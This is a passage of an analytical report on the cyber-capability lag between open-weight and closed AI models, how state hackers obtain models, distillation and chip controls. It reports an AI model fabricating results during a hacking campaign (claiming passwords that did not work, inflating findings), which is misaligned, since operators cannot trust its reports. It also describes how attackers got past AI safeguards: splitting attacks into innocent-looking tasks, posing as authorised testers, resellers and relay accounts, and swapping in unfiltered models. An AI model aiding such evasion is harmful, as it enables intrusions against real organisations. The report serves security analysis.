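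Irregular also found that some high scores may partly reflect memorisation. In another test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had memorised much of the original code, which contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Comparing code with a memorised clean version can reveal a planted flaw, but it doesn't help an attacker find one that was in the code all along. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation makes both open and closed models look better at finding flaws than they are, but doesn't necessarily make the lag look smaller.

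*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of Epoch AI, gives the longest recent estimate of the lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, merges many cyber benchmarks into one index. The top open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3, matches the scores that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The starting date for Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months makes a large difference. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from the estimate's publication in November gives April or May, which would put GLM-5.3 about level with Mythos Preview, in agreement with Anthropic. Barry's summary fits either reading. Unlike a lag counted from release, a lag counted from today keeps growing until somebody releases a better open model.

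### A test on two simulated companies

On 9 November, Wired reported on a study by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises that report in Romanian and includes the main numbers. Vals built two scenarios. In one, the model had to break into a company's network through its public website. In the harder one, it had to break into one company and use that access to reach another organisation's systems.

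GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model with restricted access, completed about 81 percent of the goals across two scenarios, and a DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73 percent. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's completed 21. If the overall scores are simple averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model did slightly better on the easier one, completing about 78 percent of the goals compared with 75 percent for OpenAI's.

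Vals measured a gap of eight percentage points in goals completed but did not estimate the lag in months. That gap could matter, because a real intruder who completes most of an attack but fails near the end may gain nothing. Four days before Wired's story, OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Cyber, a newer security model for selected customers.

The table puts the measurements together.

| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Test | Result | Lag |
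|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal tests | Not published in detail | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | Similar to Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
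| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | Code execution on 0 of 41 flaws, against 20 for the best closed models | None given |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Step 17 on average, against 28.5 | None given |
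| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Its own cyber assessment | Most cyber-capable open-weight model | Reportedly about 4 months |
| Anthropic, September 2026, in Kumari | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months, by release dates |
| Irregular, October 2026, in Help Net Security | GLM-5.3 | 13 multistage attacks | Completed 3 at least once | About 8 months at most, by release dates |
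| Barry, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Top open-weight model | 6 to 7 months |
| Vals, November 2026, in Mediafax | A DeepSeek model | Two simulated company networks | 73 percent of goals, against 81 | None given |

### Why the estimates differ

Open models do better on short, well-defined tasks than on long attacks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven months behind on the range. Irregular also found, in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, that the model did better on narrow technical tasks than on multistage attacks or open-ended searches for flaws. Lawfare cites a similar finding for Kimi 2.5, an open model from January, which was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. A state operation against an AI lab would be much more like the long attacks, so the longer lags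 are probably the better guide.

The measured gap also depends on the benchmarks. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open models have trailed by an average of four months in general ability, compared with its estimate of six to seven months for cyber work. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind in general ability and four in cyber ability. An earlier version of Epoch AI's cyber index, described in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit building, while AISI's short tasks cover a wider range of skills.

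AISI gave every model the same token limit, but tokens from open models cost much less. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. Repetition helps a model that sometimes succeeds. If Kimi K3 really finishes one run in ten, 22 runs give it a 90 percent chance of finishing at least once. Failed runs have no consequences on a test range, but in a real network each one could alert the defenders.

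Evaluators also put different amounts of effort into getting the best from each model. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models and says it probably underestimates them slightly. Prompts alone can matter, as CAISI found when GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai. A state group that spends weeks adapting one model might get more out of it than any of these testers did.

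CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full strength. That is the right comparison for a lab's own security team, but it overstates how much an attacker with an ordinary Opus or GPT account would gain over a downloadable model.

None of the ranges has people defending it. The Last Ones has no security software, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a built-in path to the goal. All the models therefore look more dangerous than they would in a well-defended network. Nobody has measured whether closed models are also better at staying hidden. If they are, the real gap is larger than the gap measured on the ranges.

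Each lag is measured from a closed model's release, so any time the lab used the model internally before then adds to its lead. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview in August, it did so five to six months after Anthropic's staff got widespread access. The measurements also leave out unpublished Chinese models.

### What four to seven months means in ability

Months are a poor measure of what a stronger model can do that a weaker one can't. One way to convert them is through task length, which evaluators measure by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate:

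ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ 4.7)

If open models lag the leading closed models by four months, the closed models could handle jobs about 1.8 times as long. With a lag of seven months, the ratio is about 2.8. So if an open model can handle jobs that take an expert two hours, the leading closed models could handle jobs of roughly 3.6 to 5.6 hours. That is a real advantage, but a skilled operator using the open model could make up part of it by splitting a long job into shorter ones.

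The formula assumes steady growth, but growth hasn't been steady. AISI describes the improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, as among the largest it has seen since it began testing. The estimate that GLM-5.2 lags by four to seven months comes from matching it to models released before those jumps. Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Epoch AI counts GPT-5.6 Sol as a second break from the trend and says past lags may not reliably predict how long open models will need to reach this level.

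GLM-5.2 matched closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026. Mythos Preview came two to five months after those models and was seven months ahead of the trend, which puts it roughly nine to twelve months of ordinary progress beyond GLM-5.2. At the February doubling rate, Mythos Preview could complete tasks about four to six times longer than GLM-5.2 could. This estimate is rough because it combines AISI's trend in task length with Epoch AI's trend in benchmark scores.

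By the same reasoning, if open models had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to reach Mythos Preview's level, or until spring 2027. GLM-5.3 reached that level on ExploitBench in four or five months, by Anthropic's count.

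## Which models do state hackers actually use?

The measured lag of four to seven months is a good guide to state attackers only if they use the downloadable models that outsiders can test. They might instead use unreleased domestic models, American closed models reached through false accounts or resellers, or stolen models. But the hackers researchers have caught often used something weaker than the best model available to them.

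### Why Chinese groups choose DeepSeek

TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hacking groups in Asia, gave the fullest account of the groups' model preferences in an August 2026 Bloomberg story republished by NDTV. It said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

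The hackers usually chose DeepSeek. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, called it "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". It is also cheap to run and easy to customise. Li said the hackers want Western models too, but getting past their safeguards takes much more effort.

TeamT5 reported that Grimfengxi wrote exploit code with DeepSeek, Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek, and Teleboyi used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Collecting addresses doesn't need a frontier model, so a group that uses DeepSeek for this might still pick a stronger model for a difficult target.

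TeamT5 had seen no attack that used Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. This is weak evidence that state hackers avoid it, because the British and American institutes published their first assessment of Kimi K3 only in July, so TeamT5 had probably had just a few weeks to catch anyone using it. Cost also matters much less to an OC5 operation, which may have up to $1 billion to spend, than to a small team.

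Some groups may run AI models at their victims' expense. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of running models inside cloud systems it had already broken into. This also lets outsiders see less of what the model is doing. Few victims would have the hardware for Kimi K3, though, which has more than two trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights).

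Other investigations also found hackers using DeepSeek. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX, an AI attack framework the Chinese group Vapor Panda used in October, mainly used DeepSeek, although CrowdStrike couldn't identify a second model involved. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai whom it didn't connect to the government. The hacker ran automated attacks with DeepSeek and barely used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

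The Zhuhai hacker used DeepSeek's own online service rather than downloading the model's weights, so DeepSeek could have seen the requests, as OpenAI did. Unlike OpenAI, however, the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of their products, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026).

### American models through false accounts and resellers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a program that lets an AI model write code and run commands on a computer. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful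 break-ins.

The operators chose the targets, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators claimed to work for security firms doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

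Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims.

Outsiders can't easily check this account. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary on the report, points out that investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. Anthropic published none, so readers have to trust its attribution to China and its estimate of Claude's share of the work. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it couldn't tell whether the group used other models.

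GTG-1002 used a product Anthropic was already selling, so the lag of open-weight models didn't slow the group down. An attacker trying to break into Anthropic would have good reason not to plan the attack with Claude, because Anthropic could read the plans. But the attacker could use another company's model, unless the labs warned each other in time.

Later cases follow a similar pattern. TeamT5 reported that a group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network after breaking in, with an operator posing as an engineer doing security tests. CyCraft, another Taiwanese security firm, found that a company selling hacking software had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The company had about ten employees and at least four hacking groups as customers. One customer's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US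 Justice Department says is backed by the Chinese government. Some state hackers may therefore be using models that a contractor chose for them.

Misuse has continued despite the bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations.

Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services, but resellers offer a way around the block. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests on to American models and make it difficult to trace who sent them. That report covers AI companies that distil American models, but hackers appear to use similar services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's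 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who get paid-tier access through intermediaries, automated sign-ups and a constant supply of new accounts. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security company TrendAI had found a suspected Chinese hacker running Claude Code inside a victim's network through such a relay. TrendAI linked the hacker to the group Earth Lamia with low confidence.

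Hackers who buy access through a reseller can hide their identity from the lab, but they still get the filtered public model because the reseller can't remove the lab's safeguards.

There is still no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that state-sponsored groups were among those increasingly targeting proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026.

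### A campaign with Claude Code, but perhaps without Claude

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found a server that hackers had left open to the internet. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes its contents, which included more than 2,400 files of stolen data, attack scripts and logs. The hackers had broken into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two Taiwanese companies. According to Hunt.io, they used Claude Code to carry out the work and DeepSeek V4-Pro for the reasoning.

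The campaign may have used Claude Code without using Claude. Claude Code is the program that gives a model its tools, and users can connect it to other models. Hunt.io describes the Chinese model DeepSeek as the "underlying reasoning model", which fits a set-up in which Claude took no part, though Hunt.io's account doesn't settle the point. If Claude wasn't involved, the requests never passed through Anthropic's filters, and the hackers had the use of an American company's software without its safeguards.

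The link to a government is also uncertain. Hunt.io found the evidence consistent with hackers based in China but declined to name a group. Deepwatch, a security company that summarised the findings, wrote that they pointed "with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators" and that deceptive prompts had got past Claude's training. Hunt.io's report supports neither claim, so the campaign is weak evidence for how state hackers use Claude.

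### Russia, North Korea and Iran

Much of the first-hand evidence on other countries comes from Google, which can see how people use its Gemini models and also investigates break-ins.

The evidence is strongest for North Korea. Google reported in May 2026 that the group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the group couldn't practically manage such a large collection of exploits without AI. Google doesn't name the model, but it is probably Gemini, since Google could see the prompts.

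Google found two malware programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organisations, and it links those attacks to Russia. Both programs contain harmless code, apparently written by a language model, that hides what they do. For example, LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Google doesn't identify the model that wrote this filler, and many models could have done it.

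The evidence on Iran is thinner. In February, Google listed Iranian groups among the government-backed hackers it was tracking, and said such hackers relied on language models for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* also describes state-backed groups using Gemini to research potential victims. These uses help spies, but they don't show that Iranian groups can find new flaws with AI.

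Chinese groups use Gemini as well, even though they have strong domestic models. UNC2814 had Gemini act as a security expert and look for flaws in router software. APT27 used it to develop a tool that Google thinks was for managing a network of relays that hide the source of attacks. APT31 used it to automatically analyze flaws and produce testing plans against American targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

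The public lag is probably a better guide to Russia, North Korea and Iran than to China. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and none of the evidence here suggests that the other three countries have a strong unpublished model. Their hackers can download the Chinese models or try to get access to the American ones.

### Which hackers researchers catch

Nobody outside can monitor a model that hackers run on their own computers, so researchers have learned about some of this use from the hackers' mistakes. Hunt.io found an open server, and CyCraft found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots. In the Zhuhai case, the hacker's AI agent exposed the files when it started a file server in the wrong folder.

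More careful hackers will be missing from this evidence, and a state would presumably use its most careful people against a frontier lab. The evidence also overstates the share of attacks that use American models, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI look for misuse and publish some of what they find.

Investigators can't always identify the model an attacker used, even when they have the attacker's tools. In July, AI agents broke into at least 85 accounts during an attack on Taiwanese government systems. Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the attack, couldn't determine which model the agents ran on, according to Lee.

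### What Chinese developers began to hold back

In July 2026, Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy, told the South China Morning Post that China might decide its most cyber-capable models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights (Shen 2026). By November, developers were moving toward withholding such models.

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that month that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Z.ai had taken a milder approach with GLM-5.3 in August, reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

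On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Bloomberg described the cyber part as a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports more precisely that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code, but only restrict exports of technology for finding flaws.

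The draft also covers powerful general models. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that passes any one of three thresholds:

- training that used at least 10^26 calculations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use

Kimi K3 passes the second threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft rules exempt open-source technology that is already public and promise simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. The rules therefore wouldn't necessarily end open-weight releases. According to ChinaTalk, companies even have a reason to release large models quickly, before the rules become final.

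A commerce ministry spokesperson said the export rule was meant to stop non-state actors and "malicious entities" from misusing the technology against infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly treats cyber-capable models as strategic assets. Both explanations are consistent with a limit on exports. Published descriptions of the rule mention no similar limit on use by companies or the government inside China.

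Public tests may now understate what Chinese developers have. The lags of four to seven months come from tests of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out before the October draft. If testers next measure Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag could appear to grow even if Chinese developers have not fallen further behind.

How much the tests understate a company's strongest model depends on how the company weakened the version it released. If the company left material on attacks out of the training data, it may never have had a stronger version. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, recommends this method as a good but imperfect compromise. If the company trained a full-strength model and weakened it afterwards, it probably still has the original. It's unclear from Bloomberg's report which method Tencent or Moonshot used.

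### What the state might receive

No public evidence shows whether Chinese developers give unreleased models to the intelligence services or the army, or which models those would be. But the Chinese government already buys hacking services, including stolen data and tools, from private companies, and it could buy a model the same way. Lee notes that a hacking group with NASA and the Senate on its target list worked for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army.

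American agencies think Beijing probably knew that Chinese firms were distilling American models, but that doesn't mean it received the firms' own models. Under the new export rules, exporters must already register listed technologies with the ministry and state who will use them and for what. ChinaTalk reads this as a way to gather data before deciding what to license. The government learns what companies plan to send abroad, but doesn't get the weights.

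A secret Chinese model far ahead of the public ones is less plausible, because training one takes a lot of computing power. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest known Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the draft's threshold. The state could combine several companies' computers, but there is no public sign that it has. A company could also have an unpublished model that is only somewhat better at hacking than its public version. This would take no extra computing power if the company kept the version it had before weakening the model for release.

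Reuters reported in June 2026 that the security company 360 was among the Chinese firms claiming to have AI models equivalent to Mythos or GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If that were true, a Chinese company would have caught up with Mythos Preview within about three months of its announcement, and about two months before GLM-5.3 matched it on ExploitBench. The lab in the first section's invented example had four usable months with a lag of six months, and would have none with a lag of two.

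But 360 sells security products and gains from the comparison with Mythos, and Infosecurity Magazine cites no independent test of its system. The claim is also vague about what is equivalent. A company can match Mythos on some tasks but not others by combining an ordinary model with good tools and a large collection of known flaws. Results on a shared benchmark such as ExploitBench would be better evidence, as would a dated list of previously unknown flaws that 360's system had found. Without such evidence, the claim is a reason to consider a shorter lag, but not to assume one.

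| Route to a model | Observed | Plausible | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable domestic models | Chinese state-linked groups use DeepSeek, mostly for routine work | They use stronger models such as Kimi K3 against important targets | What careful groups run on their own computers |
| Unreleased domestic models | Developers weaken some models before release or keep the weights | Some developers still have the stronger versions | Whether the state receives them, and whether 360's claim is true |
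| American closed models | Groups from several countries use Claude or Gemini, and some get past the safeguards for a time | Resellers hide many more users | How many go undetected, and how much the safeguards hold them back |
| Stolen weights | No confirmed theft by a state | Some groups are trying | Whether a theft has gone unreported |

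## Will the gap last?

The size of the gap depends on how fast the leading labs improve and how fast other labs catch up. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, helps other labs catch up because they can skip some of the work that went into the stronger model. A shortage of computing power slows them down, and so does restricted release, because they can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

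### How distillation works

A Chinese company that wants to distil Claude can get around Anthropic's block by using resellers, as some hackers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The company then sends huge numbers of prompts about a few skills, such as coding, and it can use the responses in several ways:

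- It can train its own model to reproduce Claude's good answers.
- It can ask Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, so that its model learns the method as well as the result.
- It can have Claude grade its model's answers and use the grades in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a score for each attempt.
- It can have Claude write thousands of practice tasks.

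Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of doing this through about 24,000 accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might look like an ordinary busy customer. Anthropic said it could see the pattern only by comparing many accounts.

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much each lab gained. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* gives the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a lot of material by comparison.

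A lab may not need accounts at all, because it could buy other people's conversations with the models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks this is much harder to prevent than direct campaigns, which may be fairly easy to stop.

### The accusations

Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to named researchers and senior staff, partly through request metadata. Outsiders can't inspect those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. But OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot in September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

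In a memorandum dated 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by these measures. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would allow sanctions against the companies responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

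In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further and called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development. The agencies say DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They may have merged several campaigns into one, but the mistake is a reason not to rely too heavily on the rest of the list.

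People who know the industry disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Neither side has published a measurement that would settle the question.

### What a copied model learns

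A distilled model can learn the skills its teacher demonstrates but learns little from requests the teacher refuses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as the reason Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but never achieved code execution on ExploitBench. The American agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic's filters block offensive cyber requests to Fable, so the data would contain plenty of programming but very few exploits.

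The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. GLM-5.2 didn't achieve code execution either, so Kimi K3's weakness may have been typical of open models that summer. Moonshot also would have had little time to train on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic had to shut off access for part of that month, and the testing institutes were already evaluating Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot probably couldn't have trained a model of that size from scratch in a few weeks, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stage of training.

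GLM-5.3 shows how a developer can get around the filters. Z.ai trained the model by having it practise cyber tasks, and according to Anthropic, it nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can check whether an exploit works, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model to supply the answers.

The White House memorandum claimed that distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this. He tested models on ten penetration-testing scenarios built from real flaws that his team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. The details weren't public, so the models couldn't have memorised them. GLM-5.1, which critics say Z.ai distilled from Opus 4.6, came out only two months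 after Opus 4.6 and did better on these scenarios.

The test had only ten scenarios, and Opus 4.6 may have refused some of the work. Two newer closed models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, beat GLM-5.1. Still, a model trained on another model's answers can plausibly overtake it, because the developer can combine answers from several models and add its own training. The American agencies say Z.ai had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026 and had also taken data from Claude.

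Lebovic's results and Kimi K3's are compatible because the tests measured different skills, breaking into a bank's website and taking control of a browser. Open models seem closer to the frontier at attacking websites. In November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models at finding planted flaws in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

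### Do chip controls slow attackers down?

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Computing power matters less to a follower than to a leader. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models fit this pattern. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2.5, roughly an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10^25 or so that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's general index.

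Followers probably need less computing power because they can see which methods worked and copy some of the results, but they still need chips to train on what they copy. Anthropic argues that chip controls therefore limit distillation as well as ordinary training. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), IAPS, the think tank that proposed differential access, also calls for policy that addresses both together.

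Chinese companies have got around the controls, partly by renting chips abroad. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. If he is right, the controls have made training more expensive and awkward but have not prevented it.

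On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese-owned companies' rental of AI chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives such companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s (an older Nvidia AI chip), according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule can slow the training of future models, but it does not affect those Chinese companies have already trained.

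It also does little to stop hackers from using a finished model. At one byte each, Kimi K3's parameters take up about two terabytes, which would fit on roughly 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Running it takes some extra memory, but one copy would still need only a small fraction of 750 chips. Smaller models cost even less to run. In the Vals test on simulated company networks, an attack with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3 in tokens, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, according to the Russian-language The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

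Chip shortages could matter more for very large-scale use, such as searching all of the world's major software for zero-days or serving hundreds of millions of customers. A team trying to get into one AI lab doesn't need that much computing power. Chip controls help preserve a lab's head start mainly by delaying the next strong Chinese model.

### Does keeping a model private delay the copies?

Copying can begin within a day of a model's release. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A lab that keeps a model internal, or offers it only to approved organisations, delays the start of copying.

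Mythos Preview is the best test so far of whether restricting access to a model preserves a lab's lead, and the results aren't encouraging for the labs. Anthropic never released it to the public, yet GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on ExploitBench in four to five months, about the usual lag. A Chinese model might have caught up sooner without the restriction. But one lab's restriction can't do much to delay copying if a rival sells a similar model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in April.

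The programmes that admit vetted defenders are also a weak point. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on security research programmes, educational accounts and startups, because fraudsters used those routes most often. Since then, it has opened Mythos to any security team that qualifies. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes how restricting access delays allied defenders, while widening it helps the people copying the models.

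OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing signs of distillation with one another by early April. The American agencies also recommend that labs subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, which would make the copied data less useful.

Chinese developers' own limits on cyber abilities could also delay the copies that reach the public.

### General ability and cyber ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the strongest models by an average of about three months in general ability since January 2023. The average for 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months. This is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the first estimate had a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that the gap shrank from 6–10 months in 2025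 to 4–7 months in 2026.

For each day in the period, Epoch AI's newer method takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date when the best closed model wasn't clearly better. To judge whether a closed model is clearly better, it redraws the benchmark results at random many times and recalculates both models' scores each time. If the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the redraws, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

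That is a generous standard. If Epoch AI instead required the open model to score higher, the average lag would be six months. Its cyber estimate seems to compare scores directly, which may explain much of the apparent difference between its general lag of four months and its cyber lag of six to seven.

The true general gap may be larger than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. The index also leaves out some of the leading labs' best models, because the labs don't release them all.

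### Why an average is a bad guide

Labs release models months apart, so the gap changes in steps. It widens when a lab releases a much better model and shrinks when an open model of similar strength comes out.

The time open models take to catch up has varied widely. By Epoch AI's measure, an open model needed about 14 months to match GPT-4. But Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet about one month after Sonnet's release. There was then no measurable gap for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

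Those two waits average seven and a half months. A lab that had planned on that average when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out would have been more than six months late. The waits were measured on general ability, but the cyber results vary too. The gap was two months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 in Lebovic's small test, and more than seven for DeepSeek V4-Pro on a long simulated attack.

Finishing repairs too late is also worse than finishing too early. A lab that finishes too early wastes some money and staff time, while one that finishes too late may have its weights stolen, which it can't undo. So a lab should plan for the gap to close near the earliest plausible date, which on this evidence is two to four months after release, and not count on having longer.

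The leading labs' own delays also affect the gap. If Chinese labs don't slow down as well, Anthropic's postponement of pretraining will shorten its lead over them by up to six weeks.

### Forecasts and what happened next

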